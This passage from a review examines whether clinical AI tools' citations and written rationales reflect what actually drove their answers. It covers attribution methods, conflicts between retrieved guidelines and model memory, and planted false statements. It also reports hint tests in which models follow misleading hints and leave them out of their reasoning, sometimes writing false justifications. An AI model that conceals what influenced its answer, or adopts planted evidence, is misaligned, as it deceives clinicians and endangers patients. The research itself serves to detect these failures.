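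Removing passages together solves that problem, but the model can still answer from what it learned in training. If it has learned that patients with mechanical valves need warfarin, it might give "warfarin" a probability of 0.93 with no passages at all. Every Δ will then be close to zero, either because the model did not use the guideline or because it used the guideline but would have reached the same answer without it.

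A large Δ is therefore good evidence that the model used a source, but a small Δ shows only that the model didn't need it. This is a problem in medicine because models are most likely to have memorised the best-known recommendations, which often appear in several guidelines.

### ContextCite

With dozens of sentences in a prompt, there are far too many combinations to remove them all. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the effects from a small random sample. Their method works as follows:

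1. Split the retrieved text into sentences.
2. Make 32 versions of the prompt, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. Calculate the probability p of the original claim under each version and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this value from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight is its score.

The fitting method, LASSO, sets most of the weights to zero, which suits the problem because a claim usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 versions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. The 32 extra runs still take about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, but a system can do them in parallel and only when a user asks.

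Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite's scores by removing the top-ranked sentences and measuring how far the claim's probability fell. On Wikipedia questions and news summaries, ContextCite did at least as well as removing one sentence at a time, and better than methods that use attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. A smaller test with Llama-3-70B gave similar results. ContextCite also ranked malicious instructions hidden in the retrieved text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. These results show only that the method predicts the effects of removal, which is narrower than showing where a claim came from.

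Random removal partly solves the problem of duplicate sources. If two passages each suffice, both will be missing from about a quarter of the versions, and the linear model will assign each passage about half of their joint effect. But each passage's share shrinks quickly with more duplicates. With five such passages, all five are missing from only one version in 32 on average, and each gets about a sixteenth of the effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the method to be less reliable when many sources contain the same information. They also point out that it gives no credit to a source whose content the model had already learned and did not rely on. That is correct for a test of use, but it may confuse a reader who can see that the source supports the claim.

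The method can also miss a source that influenced a claim indirectly. Suppose an answer reads, "This patient should take warfarin. Regular blood tests will therefore be necessary." The second sentence follows from the first, and the test leaves the first in place. Removing the guideline passage may therefore barely change the probability of the second sentence, even though the passage led the model to recommend warfarin.

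### Attention and gradients

Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it used a source. When a language model generates a token, a mechanism called attention assigns a weight to each earlier token. Adding up the weights on each passage gives a rough measure of how much the model drew on it. Gradients instead measure how much the probability of a word would change if the numbers representing each input token changed slightly.

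Both methods require much less computation than dozens of removals, but high attention to a passage does not prove that the passage changed the answer. How well attention works also varies by model. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, it performed nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini, another small model.

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, combine gradients with a comparison of the model's predictions with and without the documents. Their method, MIRAGE, first finds the words in the answer that depend on the retrieved text. For the word at position i it calculates:

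mᵢ = KL(P with documents ‖ P without documents)

Here P is the model's set of probabilities for the next word, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero if the documents don't change the probabilities.

For each word with a high score, the method then finds the word that the model would have preferred without the documents. In the valve example, this might be "apixaban" where the answer has "warfarin", so the test focuses on the choice of drug, which is what matters to the doctor. The method uses gradients to find which words in the prompt most affect the gap between the two probabilities, and it cites the documents containing those words.

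Qi and colleagues compared these citations with human judgements on short factual questions in five languages. The best version agreed with people 86.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for an entailment classifier run on translated text. However, people had judged whether each document supported the answer, not whether the model had used it. Agreement with them is evidence that the citations are plausible but, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, a poor test of whether they are faithful.

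### Comparing the methods

Abbas and colleagues could make a more direct comparison because they already knew from changing the facts which claims came from memory. They scored ten methods by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one from the passages. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model. ContextCite, which Abbas and colleagues ran only on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.51, no better than guessing. That model had only 35 claims from memory, so the estimate is imprecise, but even the top of its 95% interval was about 0.6. Abbas and colleagues attribute the low scores to redundancy, because removing a passage changes little when other passages or the model's memory can also produce the claim. They tested only versions of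 measures that use neither attention nor gradients, so the comparison does not show how well methods like MIRAGE would do.

The entailment classifier averaged 0.51. Abbas and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the citation will pass a support check. This argument is sound for ordinary answers but does not fit this experiment, because the edit had removed the remembered number from every passage. The cited passages no longer supported the claims from memory, and a careful check should have rejected them. The result mainly shows that these classifiers fail to detect a changed date.

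The best methods compared the model's predictions with and without the passages at the exact position of the disputed number, and averaged 0.79. This is still too low to be useful when most claims come from the passages, because at any threshold, more than half of the warnings would be false for every model.

These methods also mostly detect what the model can produce from memory rather than what it used to answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, but in 191 of those cases it still followed the edited passage when given one. A tool for doctors that flagged every claim the model could make from memory would therefore flag many claims that came from the guideline.

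### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that control whether it adds a citation. They used short questions with a single fact as the answer, such as the capital of Uganda. The model received each question twice, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same form. The instructions were to cite the document only if it was relevant.

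Their method, activation patching, copies some of the model's internal numbers (activations) from one run into the other. If the behaviour changes, the copied part helps to control it. The researchers measured the model's preference for "[", which opens a citation, over a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. They scored each patch as follows:

score = (patched preference − preference with the irrelevant document) / (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document)

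If the preference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after the patch, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.5. The patch has restored half of the difference. (These numbers are invented.)

Copying the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question is identical in both runs. This activation seems to record that the same name appeared earlier in the document. The activation at the answer itself, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model cites largely by matching names between the question and the document, through a process that runs partly in parallel with the one that produces the answer.

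No single component determines whether the model cites a source. Disrupting one attention head, a small unit that passes information between words, removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour. But restoring any one head typically brought back only 10% to 30%, which suggests that several conditions must be met before the model cites.

The researchers then strengthened or weakened the components they had found. Strengthening them by a fifth restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the accuracy of the answers. Weakening them removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. Because the citations changed while the answers stayed much the same, these results support the idea that citing and answering are partly separate processes. On harder questions that needed several documents, adjusting the same components raised the share with exactly the right citations only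 from 0.1% to 2.4%.

If clinical tools cite in this way, they would tend to cite recommendation 1.6.3 for a question about atrial fibrillation because both name the disease, whether or not the recommendation had anything to do with the answer. The finding also fits the planted-phrase tests, in which copying a few words from the answer into a document led the model to cite it, but van Dort and Heuss found a match between the document and the question.

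It is too early to generalise from this study, which covers one small model and, for the main analysis, questions that all had the same structure and a single one-sentence document. The relevant and irrelevant documents differed both in the name they mentioned and in whether they contained the answer. Testing a document that named Uganda but not its capital would have shown whether the model was matching names or checking the content. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they inferred that the two processes are separate without observing both.

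### Medical questions and larger models

The tests of inline citations described so far mostly used Wikipedia questions. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used attention weights to choose citations for summaries of radiology reports and doctor-patient conversations. Its program, ClinTrace, averages the weights across the whole model, assigns each generated word to the source sentence with the most attention, and cites the sentences that were assigned enough words.

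On radiology reports, its citations had an F1 score (overlap with a reference list of supporting sentences) of 92 for a general model, Qwen3-8B, and 97 for a model with extra medical training. When asked to cite their own sources, the two models scored 29 and 33, only slightly above the 27 and 28 for citations chosen at random. Models of this size are evidently poor at reporting which sentences support their summaries, although larger ones may do better.

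These results do not show that the attention-based citations are faithful. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, made the reference list by judging which sentences supported each statement, and Yan and colleagues describe their method as correlational, not causal. Summarising a report is also an easier case than citing a guideline, because a model can't have memorised a new patient's X-ray findings and has to take most of them from the report, whereas it may already have memorised much of a guideline.

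Causal evidence on medical questions comes from less direct tests. Balanos and colleagues found that deletions from a knowledge graph sometimes changed answers to exam questions, but this tested graph paths rather than citations. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that recent Gemini models scored lower when given superseded articles than when answering from memory. The retrieved text must therefore have influenced some answers, even though these models are much stronger than those in most of the citation tests. This doesn't establish whether any particular citation pointed to the text that influenced the answer.

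There is little evidence on citations by larger models. Command-R+, the largest model in these experiments, dates from 2024. The rise within the Qwen family might mean that bigger models answer from memory more often because they have memorized more. But the pattern was unclear among the three largest, and Llama-3.1-8B had a higher rate than a Qwen model nearly twice its size. We can only guess whether results at 15 billion parameters extend to today's leading models.

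Methods that need a model's internal probabilities are hard to apply to commercial models, because outsiders usually can't obtain them. But anyone who controls the retrieved passages can paste in a phrase or change a fact and compare the answers. The companies that make clinical tools control these passages and could run both tests on guideline questions, though they would have to generate each answer again.

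## When the evidence contradicts what the model learned

When a retrieved passage agrees with what the model learned in training, the answer could have come from either. If the model learned to recommend warfarin for the patient with the mechanical valve but the passage recommends apixaban, the answer shows which one the model followed. Conflicts like this also matter most to patients, because either the passage or what the model learned must be wrong for the patient.

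### Where conflicts come from

Many conflicts arise because medicine changes after training ends. *CLEAR* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) cites a count of 289 new clinical guidelines in 2024, 29% more than in 2023. A model trained before the 2023 atrial fibrillation guideline would have learned a weaker recommendation for catheter ablation than the current one. New drugs and safety warnings cause the same problem.

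Local protocols can also differ from what the model learned. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. An audit of its answers found 16 cases where two retrieved passages conflicted. For example, a field reference advises repeating emergency contraception if the patient vomits within three hours of taking it, while the World Health Organization (WHO) sets the limit at two hours. One of these passages will contradict whichever limit the model learned.

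Retracted papers can remain in a model's memory or turn up in a search. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models classed 82% to 88% of them as not retracted.

Finally, the search may return a passage that is true but applies to other patients, such as recommendation 1.6.3 for the patient with the valve. The model should then keep the answer it learned, but it should abandon that answer if the guideline has been revised. The prompt may not indicate whether the passage reflects a revision or applies to other patients.

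### Altering a dose

In the basic experiment, researchers change a fact in a passage, as Abbas and colleagues did, but first ask the model the question without any documents to see how it answers from training alone. They then give it the altered passage and record whether its new answer matches the passage, its first answer or neither.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) did this with 1,294 questions, 249 of them about drug doses in UpToDate. They made ten versions of each dose by multiplying it by different factors between 0.1 and 10. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The UpToDate page gave 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the page.

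| Dose in the passage | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (unaltered) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o accepted the correction but also accepted a dose 50% too high. Across the whole test, models followed a passage less often when its value was further from their own answer, or when they had given that answer a high probability. This offers some protection against extreme doses, but models are more likely to accept a moderately wrong dose, and a busy doctor is probably more likely to miss it too.

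The next table covers all six subjects in the test, which also included news and sports records.

| Model | Followed a wrong passage when its memory was right | Followed a right passage when its memory was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama-3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted corrections equally often, but GPT-4o accepted about twice as many errors. A model can therefore reject more wrong passages without rejecting more correct ones. Wu and colleagues also report 15.7% for Claude Opus, half the 31% in the table, apparently because it is a share of all conflicts, including those in which the passage was right.

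### Contradictory health documents

These models are now old, and a single altered number is an artificial conflict. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) used real web pages instead. Each of its 920 cases pairs a yes-or-no health question with one document that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) ran the same test on six small open models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

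| Documents in the prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini | Average of six open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 80.2 | 82.4 |
| Correct only | 97.5 | 95.5 | 91.6 |
| Incorrect only | 64.5 | 42.3 | 42.5 |
| Correct, then incorrect | 94.5 | 83.3 | 82.5 |
| Incorrect, then correct | 81.1 | 78.8 | 71.4 |

An incorrect document on its own made the models' answers much worse. But the prompts told the models to answer from the documents, so a model that repeated an error was partly following instructions. The result is still relevant to clinical tools because some give their models the same instruction. The rates also depend on the set-up. With only the incorrect document, the medical model Meditron3-8B scored 60.8% in the first study and 42.8% in the second.

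Reversing the order of the documents changed 11% to 25% of the open models' answers, although the order should not matter. The ranking of search results could therefore change the advice a doctor receives even when the prompt contains the right passage. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) found in *Contradictions in Context* that five models answered questions about medicines less accurately when similar PubMed abstracts contradicted each other.

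Models accepted medical errors more often from realistic hospital discharge notes than from social media, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Giving more weight to sources that appear authoritative is generally reasonable, but it makes an error in a guideline collection especially dangerous.

### Implausible treatments

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this deference goes. The researchers took questions about clinical trials and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a poison. Nine models mostly drew the same conclusions as they had about the real treatment. One suggested that a SIM card might be a flat, absorbable material. A prompt that encouraged scepticism helped little: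 the altered treatments raised each model's share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average.

The questions asked what the studies showed, so a model that summarised them accurately had arguably done its job, but it failed to warn that the treatment was absurd or dangerous. The wording of the questions may also explain why these models accepted poisons while GPT-4o rejected a tenfold dose of olanzapine. The olanzapine question left the dose open, whereas these questions took the false treatment for granted and the trial reports repeated it throughout.

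### Revised guidelines

Guideline revisions are a more realistic test, because the new text is usually right. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes between editions of clinical guidelines for *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new edition. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct and included the whole revision.

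The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected the change in 98.0% of answers, was clinically correct in 91.6% and included the whole revision in 77.9%. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the figures were 90.8%, 80.2% and 58.5%. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and found 144 incomplete, including 61 that were clinically wrong.

Only a minority of these failures were cases of old knowledge overriding the new guideline. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers, and many of its other errors were omissions, such as a missing condition. It kept outdated content more often when a revision changed the strength of a recommendation (10.7%) or restricted the patients it covered (9.2%) than when the revision added a new recommendation (3.0%). A new exclusion for mechanical valves would be such a restriction. Some of the outdated content may have come from the prompt, which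 also included the old recommendation, rather than from the model's memory.

Zeng and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence. This reduced outdated content to 4.3%, but the share of complete answers hardly changed, at 59.3%, so telling a model which source to prioritize does not ensure that it uses all of that source.

### Fifteen false statements in a knowledge graph

Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, planted errors in HEG-TKG, a system designed for doctors. It covers six neuromuscular diseases in three pairs that doctors easily confuse. Its knowledge graph holds 6,316 relations, each with the PubMed ID of a source, and includes the usual ages for milestones such as losing the ability to walk. GPT-4.1 writes each answer from the relations a search retrieves, 181 on average.

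The researchers inserted 15 false clinical statements, five for each pair of diseases. GPT-4.1 still gave the correct answer in 12 cases. In one, it mixed the false statement, about nerve conduction, with correct knowledge. In the other two, it followed the false statement:

- One stated that corticosteroids are contraindicated in Duchenne muscular dystrophy and speed up muscle degeneration. They are in fact standard treatment.
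- The other stated that corticosteroids are the first choice for Guillain-Barré syndrome and that intravenous immunoglobulin is ineffective, which reverses the evidence.

With only 15 tests, the true rate of resistance could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 93%. Both failures concerned treatment, and Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the model's memory gives less protection on treatment questions. Two cases are too few to establish this, but the possibility matters because wrong treatment advice can harm a patient directly.

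Resisting the planted evidence would have protected patients in the other 12 cases. It also means the evidence did not determine the answer, and a model that disregards a false statement about corticosteroids might also disregard a true one that is new. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the resistance to memory, but other retrieved relations may have contributed by contradicting the planted statement. A removal test could help distinguish the two explanations.

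Ahmed and colleagues argue that the system is safe despite the failures because a doctor can trace every claim to its source, but this protects patients only if someone checks the sources. A doctor who opened the paper cited for the claim about Duchenne should discover that it does not call corticosteroids harmful. This is an advantage over an answer without sources, and three neurologists rated HEG-TKG's answers as more verifiable than those GPT-4.1 gave from memory.

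The paper's figures suggest that checking would be difficult. Only 37% of claims have a citation beside them, and for the rest the doctor has to consult a stored list of all the evidence retrieved. In an audit of 200 cited claims, the abstract directly supported 53%, contradicted 1% and did neither for the rest. Doctors would often find that an abstract doesn't confirm a claim, so they would have little reason to treat this as a sign of a planted error. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that checking a typical answer without citations takes about 70 minutes and that their system saves 50% to 64% of that time. That leaves at least 25 minutes of checking, and they assume a consultation lasts 15 minutes.

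The doctors who most need such a tool are the least likely to suspect that it is wrong. A neuromuscular specialist would probably reject the statement about Duchenne at once. A family doctor who has never treated the disease might accept it, especially with a citation attached. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians tended to follow wrong advice when they thought the sources supported it.

### When to follow the source

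A model that always follows retrieved text will repeat its errors, and one that always answers from memory will miss every revision. The right balance depends on how often the text is right when the two disagree. If that share is s, the ClashEval results for Claude Opus give:

accuracy = 0.901 × s + 0.585 × (1 − s)

A model that always followed the text would be more accurate than Claude Opus only if the text were right in more than about 86% of conflicts. In an analysis cited in the CLEAR paper, external evidence was right in 52.6% of conflicts and the model's memory in 47.4%. At that rate, Claude Opus would score 75% and a model that always followed the text would score 53%.

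A well-maintained collection of current guidelines should be right far more often than that, so deferring to it is a sensible default. The diabetes system that Hu and colleagues built supports this, since its answers contradicted the guidelines much less often with retrieval than without. Results from open web search don't warrant the same trust.

But even an accurate collection can return a passage that doesn't apply to the patient. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested how misleading passages affect six open models, using questions the models could answer from memory on subjects such as minimum wages in US states. A true passage about the wrong year, place or entity led the models to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases, and a false passage did so in 75.4%. When the prompt also contained the correct passage, these rates fell to 0.9% and 21.0%.

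Retrieving the passage that contains the exclusion is therefore probably the best protection for the patient with the mechanical valve. Telling the model to use only applicable text is a worse option. In MisleadQA, this instruction roughly halved the errors caused by true but inapplicable passages, mainly because the models declined to answer more often, and it lowered accuracy even when the correct passage was present. The valve case is also harder than the test, because the test passages stated which year or place they described, while recommendation 1.6.3 doesn't mention valves.

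### Declining to answer or reporting the disagreement

A system could decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. The model's own confidence is a poor guide. When the open models in Han and colleagues' study had only an incorrect document, their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Han and colleagues therefore trained a detector to estimate the risk r of a confident error and combined it with the model's confidence c:

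score = 0.5 × c − 0.5 × r

The system answers only the questions with the highest scores. When the documents were incorrect, this raised accuracy on the answered questions by 7 to 33 points compared with using confidence alone, depending on how many questions the system declined. However, the detector was trained on cases with incorrect documents, and in clinical use nobody can know in advance that the documents are incorrect. A detector trained on the other conditions did no better than guessing.

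CLEAR tries to resolve the conflict instead. It generates separate answers from the model's memory, a local collection and a live search, then compares the answers and their evidence. If the answers from memory and the local collection agree, the live search can overturn them only with credible evidence that directly addresses the disagreement. If the disagreement remains unresolved, CLEAR searches again on the disputed point. With a small open model, it beat the best alternative by 11.3 and 13.7 points on two medical tests, but extra retrieval did not consistently help where the model already did well from memory. CLEAR is also designed to give one answer, so a doctor might never learn that the sources disagreed.

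*ARCagent* (2026) describes a system that reports disagreements between guidelines on ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome). Its developers keep a register of passages known to conflict, and the answer attributes each position to its source. The system can therefore report a conflict that the model fails to detect, but only if the conflict is already in the register. The register doesn't include conflicts between a guideline and what the model learned in training.

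A tool could reveal conflicts between the retrieved passages and what the model learned in training by answering each question with and without the passages and showing the doctor when the two answers differ. For the patient with the valve, it might show that the NICE recommendation favours a DOAC but that the model's answer without the passages was warfarin, which would give the doctor a reason to look for an exclusion in the recommendation. Mo and colleagues tried something similar by giving two models their own remembered answers alongside the evidence, and it helped only slightly. However, a doctor can investigate a disagreement further, while those models had only the evidence they were given.

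However, the tool would also raise an alarm whenever a guideline had correctly changed since the model's training, so doctors might learn to ignore the alarms. Showing the guideline's date beside the model's training cut-off would help them tell a recent revision from a passage that doesn't fit the patient.

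## Whether a written rationale gives the actual basis of a prediction

Clinical tools often explain their answers in prose as well as citing sources. This prose, called the rationale, may be a sentence or two after the recommendation or several paragraphs of step-by-step reasoning before it. A citation is a smaller explanation of the same kind, and both can be medically sound without showing how the model reached its answer.

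How to test a rationale depends on what made the prediction. When a doctor asks a chatbot which anticoagulant to prescribe, the same language model chooses the drug and writes the rationale. In other tools, a separate program makes the prediction, such as a sepsis risk score, and a language model then explains it using retrieved guidelines. That language model has no information about how the program works unless the developers supply it.

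### Explaining another program's risk score

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose a hospital program estimates a patient's risk p by adding up contributions to the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). These numbers are invented:

| Input | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting point: average patient (5% risk) | −2.94 |
| Doctor ordered blood cultures within two hours | +1.60 |
| Doctor ordered a second lactate test | +0.90 |
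| Lactate of 2.4 mmol/L | +0.15 |
| Systolic blood pressure of 98 mmHg | +0.10 |
| Everything else | −0.20 |
| Total | −0.39 |

A total of −0.39 corresponds to a risk of about 40%. A language model receives the score and the patient's record, retrieves a sepsis guideline, and writes that the risk is high because lactate is raised and blood pressure is low. This explanation is medically sound. *T-FIX* (2025), which lists expert criteria for explanations of sepsis risk, includes a lactate of at least 2 mmol/L and counts a systolic pressure of 100 or less as a warning sign. But the two findings account for only a tenth of the amount by which this patient's score exceeds the average. If the patient's lab orders had followed an average pattern, the program would have put the risk at about 5%.

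Lab orders are a legitimate predictor. *T-FIX* also lists early cultures or antibiotics, because they show that a clinician suspects a serious infection. But the doctor who ordered the cultures already has that suspicion. If she believes that lactate and blood pressure produced the score, she may treat the 40% as independent confirmation, when it mostly reflects her own suspicion. She also can't tell from the explanation that the scores will rise if the hospital starts ordering cultures routinely.

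Retrieving guidelines doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. A sepsis guideline has plenty of text about lactate but none about how much weight one hospital's program gives to a lab order. A search for supporting passages is therefore more likely to back the lactate explanation, even when the prediction was based on the lab order.

In some published systems, the explaining step receives information about the predictor, usually from SHAP. This method takes the difference between a patient's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs, as in the table. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) describes one such system for people with type 2 diabetes. A small neural network estimates the risk of chronic kidney disease, SHAP identifies the important inputs, and the system adds context from guidelines, such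 as what to do when long-term blood sugar is very high. Clinicians found this context helpful in structured feedback sessions. Their approval is evidence that the context is useful, but it doesn't show that the context matches the network's basis for the prediction. One of the important inputs was a category called "other skin disorders", and a diabetes guideline is unlikely to explain why that should raise a kidney risk score.

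*Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) examines separately whether a language model's explanations of predicted deaths in intensive care are clinically plausible and whether they agree with SHAP. The sepsis explanation above would be plausible but agree poorly with SHAP. SHAP is itself an incomplete standard. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* that it shows which inputs influenced a prediction but not what associations the program has learned.

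Changing an input is a more direct test. In the example, deleting the culture order from the record lowers the risk from 40% to 12%. If the explanation still gives the same two reasons in the same words, it does not track the score. Developers can easily run this test on thousands of records because they control the predictor.

### The hint test

When one model both decides and explains, there is no separate list of contributions to compare with the rationale. Researchers instead add something to the prompt that should sway the answer, then check whether the rationale admits it. The approach goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *CRoS* (2026) sets out a careful version:

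1. Ask the model a question and keep it only if the answer is right.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example "A cardiologist thinks the answer is apixaban".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Have another model judge whether the rationale acknowledges the hint's influence.

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose rationale acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

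If the hint changes 40 out of 100 answers and the rationales for 10 of those 40 mention it, the acknowledgment rate is 25%. *CRoS* uses open-ended questions because a model choosing among four options would sometimes pick the hinted one by chance.

This test is useful because the researchers know one real cause of the answer. A doctor who reads "apixaban, because it needs no routine blood tests" sees an ordinary medical argument and cannot tell that the cardiologist's opinion changed the answer.

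*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. A Brazilian news report, Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), gives the main results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers, which is worse than not mentioning the hint.

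Rates are much lower when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found after-the-fact rationalisation rates of 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.49% for ChatGPT-4o and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These figures are compatible with the 25% because the hint test includes only answers that a known influence has already changed. It measures how often a model leaves such an influence out of its rationale, not how often one is present.

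### Hints in medical questions

Afolabi and colleagues gave three commercial models 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of cases and the other two models' almost never did, but Claude followed wrong hints about as often as they did.

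The high rates of compliance aren't very surprising, since the hint is a flat statement from the user and a model might reasonably treat it as an instruction. The models' failure to acknowledge the hint is more worrying. A keyword search counted the acknowledgements, and it may have missed subtle ones but is unlikely to have missed most. A doctor might not notice anything wrong either. When five physicians rated the same three models' answers to patients' questions, without hints, they flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of ratings.

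An earlier benchmark, MedOmni-45° (2025), used seven kinds of hint and checked the reasoning instead of the final answer. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) directly compared the reasoning with the final answer. It also compared two kinds of misleading sentence on the same 8,627 questions. One was a fabricated clinical claim that supports a wrong option, and the other was a bare assertion that that option is correct. The study measured disclosure on 1,153 of the questions by counting the responses that did not mention the sentence.

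| Model | Chose the wrong option after false evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Response did not mention the evidence | Response did not mention the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion was more persuasive and less visible than false evidence. In tools that retrieve guidelines, false evidence resembles a bad passage, while an assertion resembles something the doctor types in passing, such as "I'm thinking of apixaban". An assertion attributed to an authority raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 points, compared with 53 for one with no stated source and only 4 for one attributed to the patient. A doctor's opinion probably counts as coming from an authority.

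Depending on the model, 61% to 88% of responses that did not mention the assertion had still followed it. For unmentioned evidence, the share was only 2% to 15%, so a model that did not mention the evidence had usually ignored the claim.

The models' reasoning traces, the text they write before the response, revealed far more than the responses did. Between 81% and 98% of traces mentioned the misleading sentence. This is much higher than Chen and colleagues' 25%, but a trace counted if it mentioned the sentence at all, even to reject it, which is a lower bar than admitting the sentence's influence. Companies with leading models usually withhold the full trace, so the doctor sees only the response.

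### What silence about a hint means

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that the hint test is too harsh, because a rationale may leave out a hint only because it is incomplete, as any short explanation is, and not because it misrepresents the model's reasoning. According to Exame, more than half of the rationales that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures for some models.

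They also generated many rationales for each question and measured how often at least one of k rationales mentioned the hint. For one small model, Gemma 3 4B, and one type of hint, this reached almost 90% with 16 rationales. The other two models stayed below 50%. But this measure rises with k even when each rationale is unlikely to mention the hint. If each had only a 13% chance, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. A doctor reads one rationale, so the rate for a single rationale matters more in practice.

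Linzmayer and Elhadad's stronger argument is that a misleading sentence in the question can influence the answer through the written reasoning without being mentioned there. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes ways to test this by stopping a model partway through its reasoning and having it continue many times. Linzmayer and Elhadad used a similar method on 40 traces from the smallest model they tested, all of which reached the wrong answer without mentioning the misleading sentence. They cut each trace at various points, attached the first part to the same question without the misleading sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. If the model still gave the wrong answer, the misleading sentence must have influenced it through the written reasoning.

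With false evidence, the wrong answer typically reached a probability of at least 50% about a third of the way through the trace, compared with nearly three-quarters of the way through with a bare assertion. The rationales therefore helped cause the answer, but they left out what had distorted them. A reader could in principle have found the faulty step, but not the reason for it.

### Whether the reasoning affects the answer

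Other tests remove or corrupt parts of a rationale. Afolabi and colleagues had each model list up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They blanked out one quoted phrase at a time and asked the model again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, so the researchers conclude that many steps did not causally affect it.

That conclusion is too strong. Exam questions often contain several findings that point to the same diagnosis, so this test has the same weakness as removing one passage at a time. The study also reports that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them. But it calculated the improvement rate only over questions the model had first got wrong, and ChatGPT-5 had eight of these. Overall accuracy fell by one to five points.

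*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) is broader, covering 14 models and four medical benchmarks. Corrupting the written reasoning left accuracy essentially unchanged. Clinically meaningful edits to the question changed neither the reasoning nor the answer in 72.9% of cases. Two clinicians judged the original answer still defensible after 98.5% of these edits, so the models were mostly right to keep it, but their reasoning should have reflected the new information.

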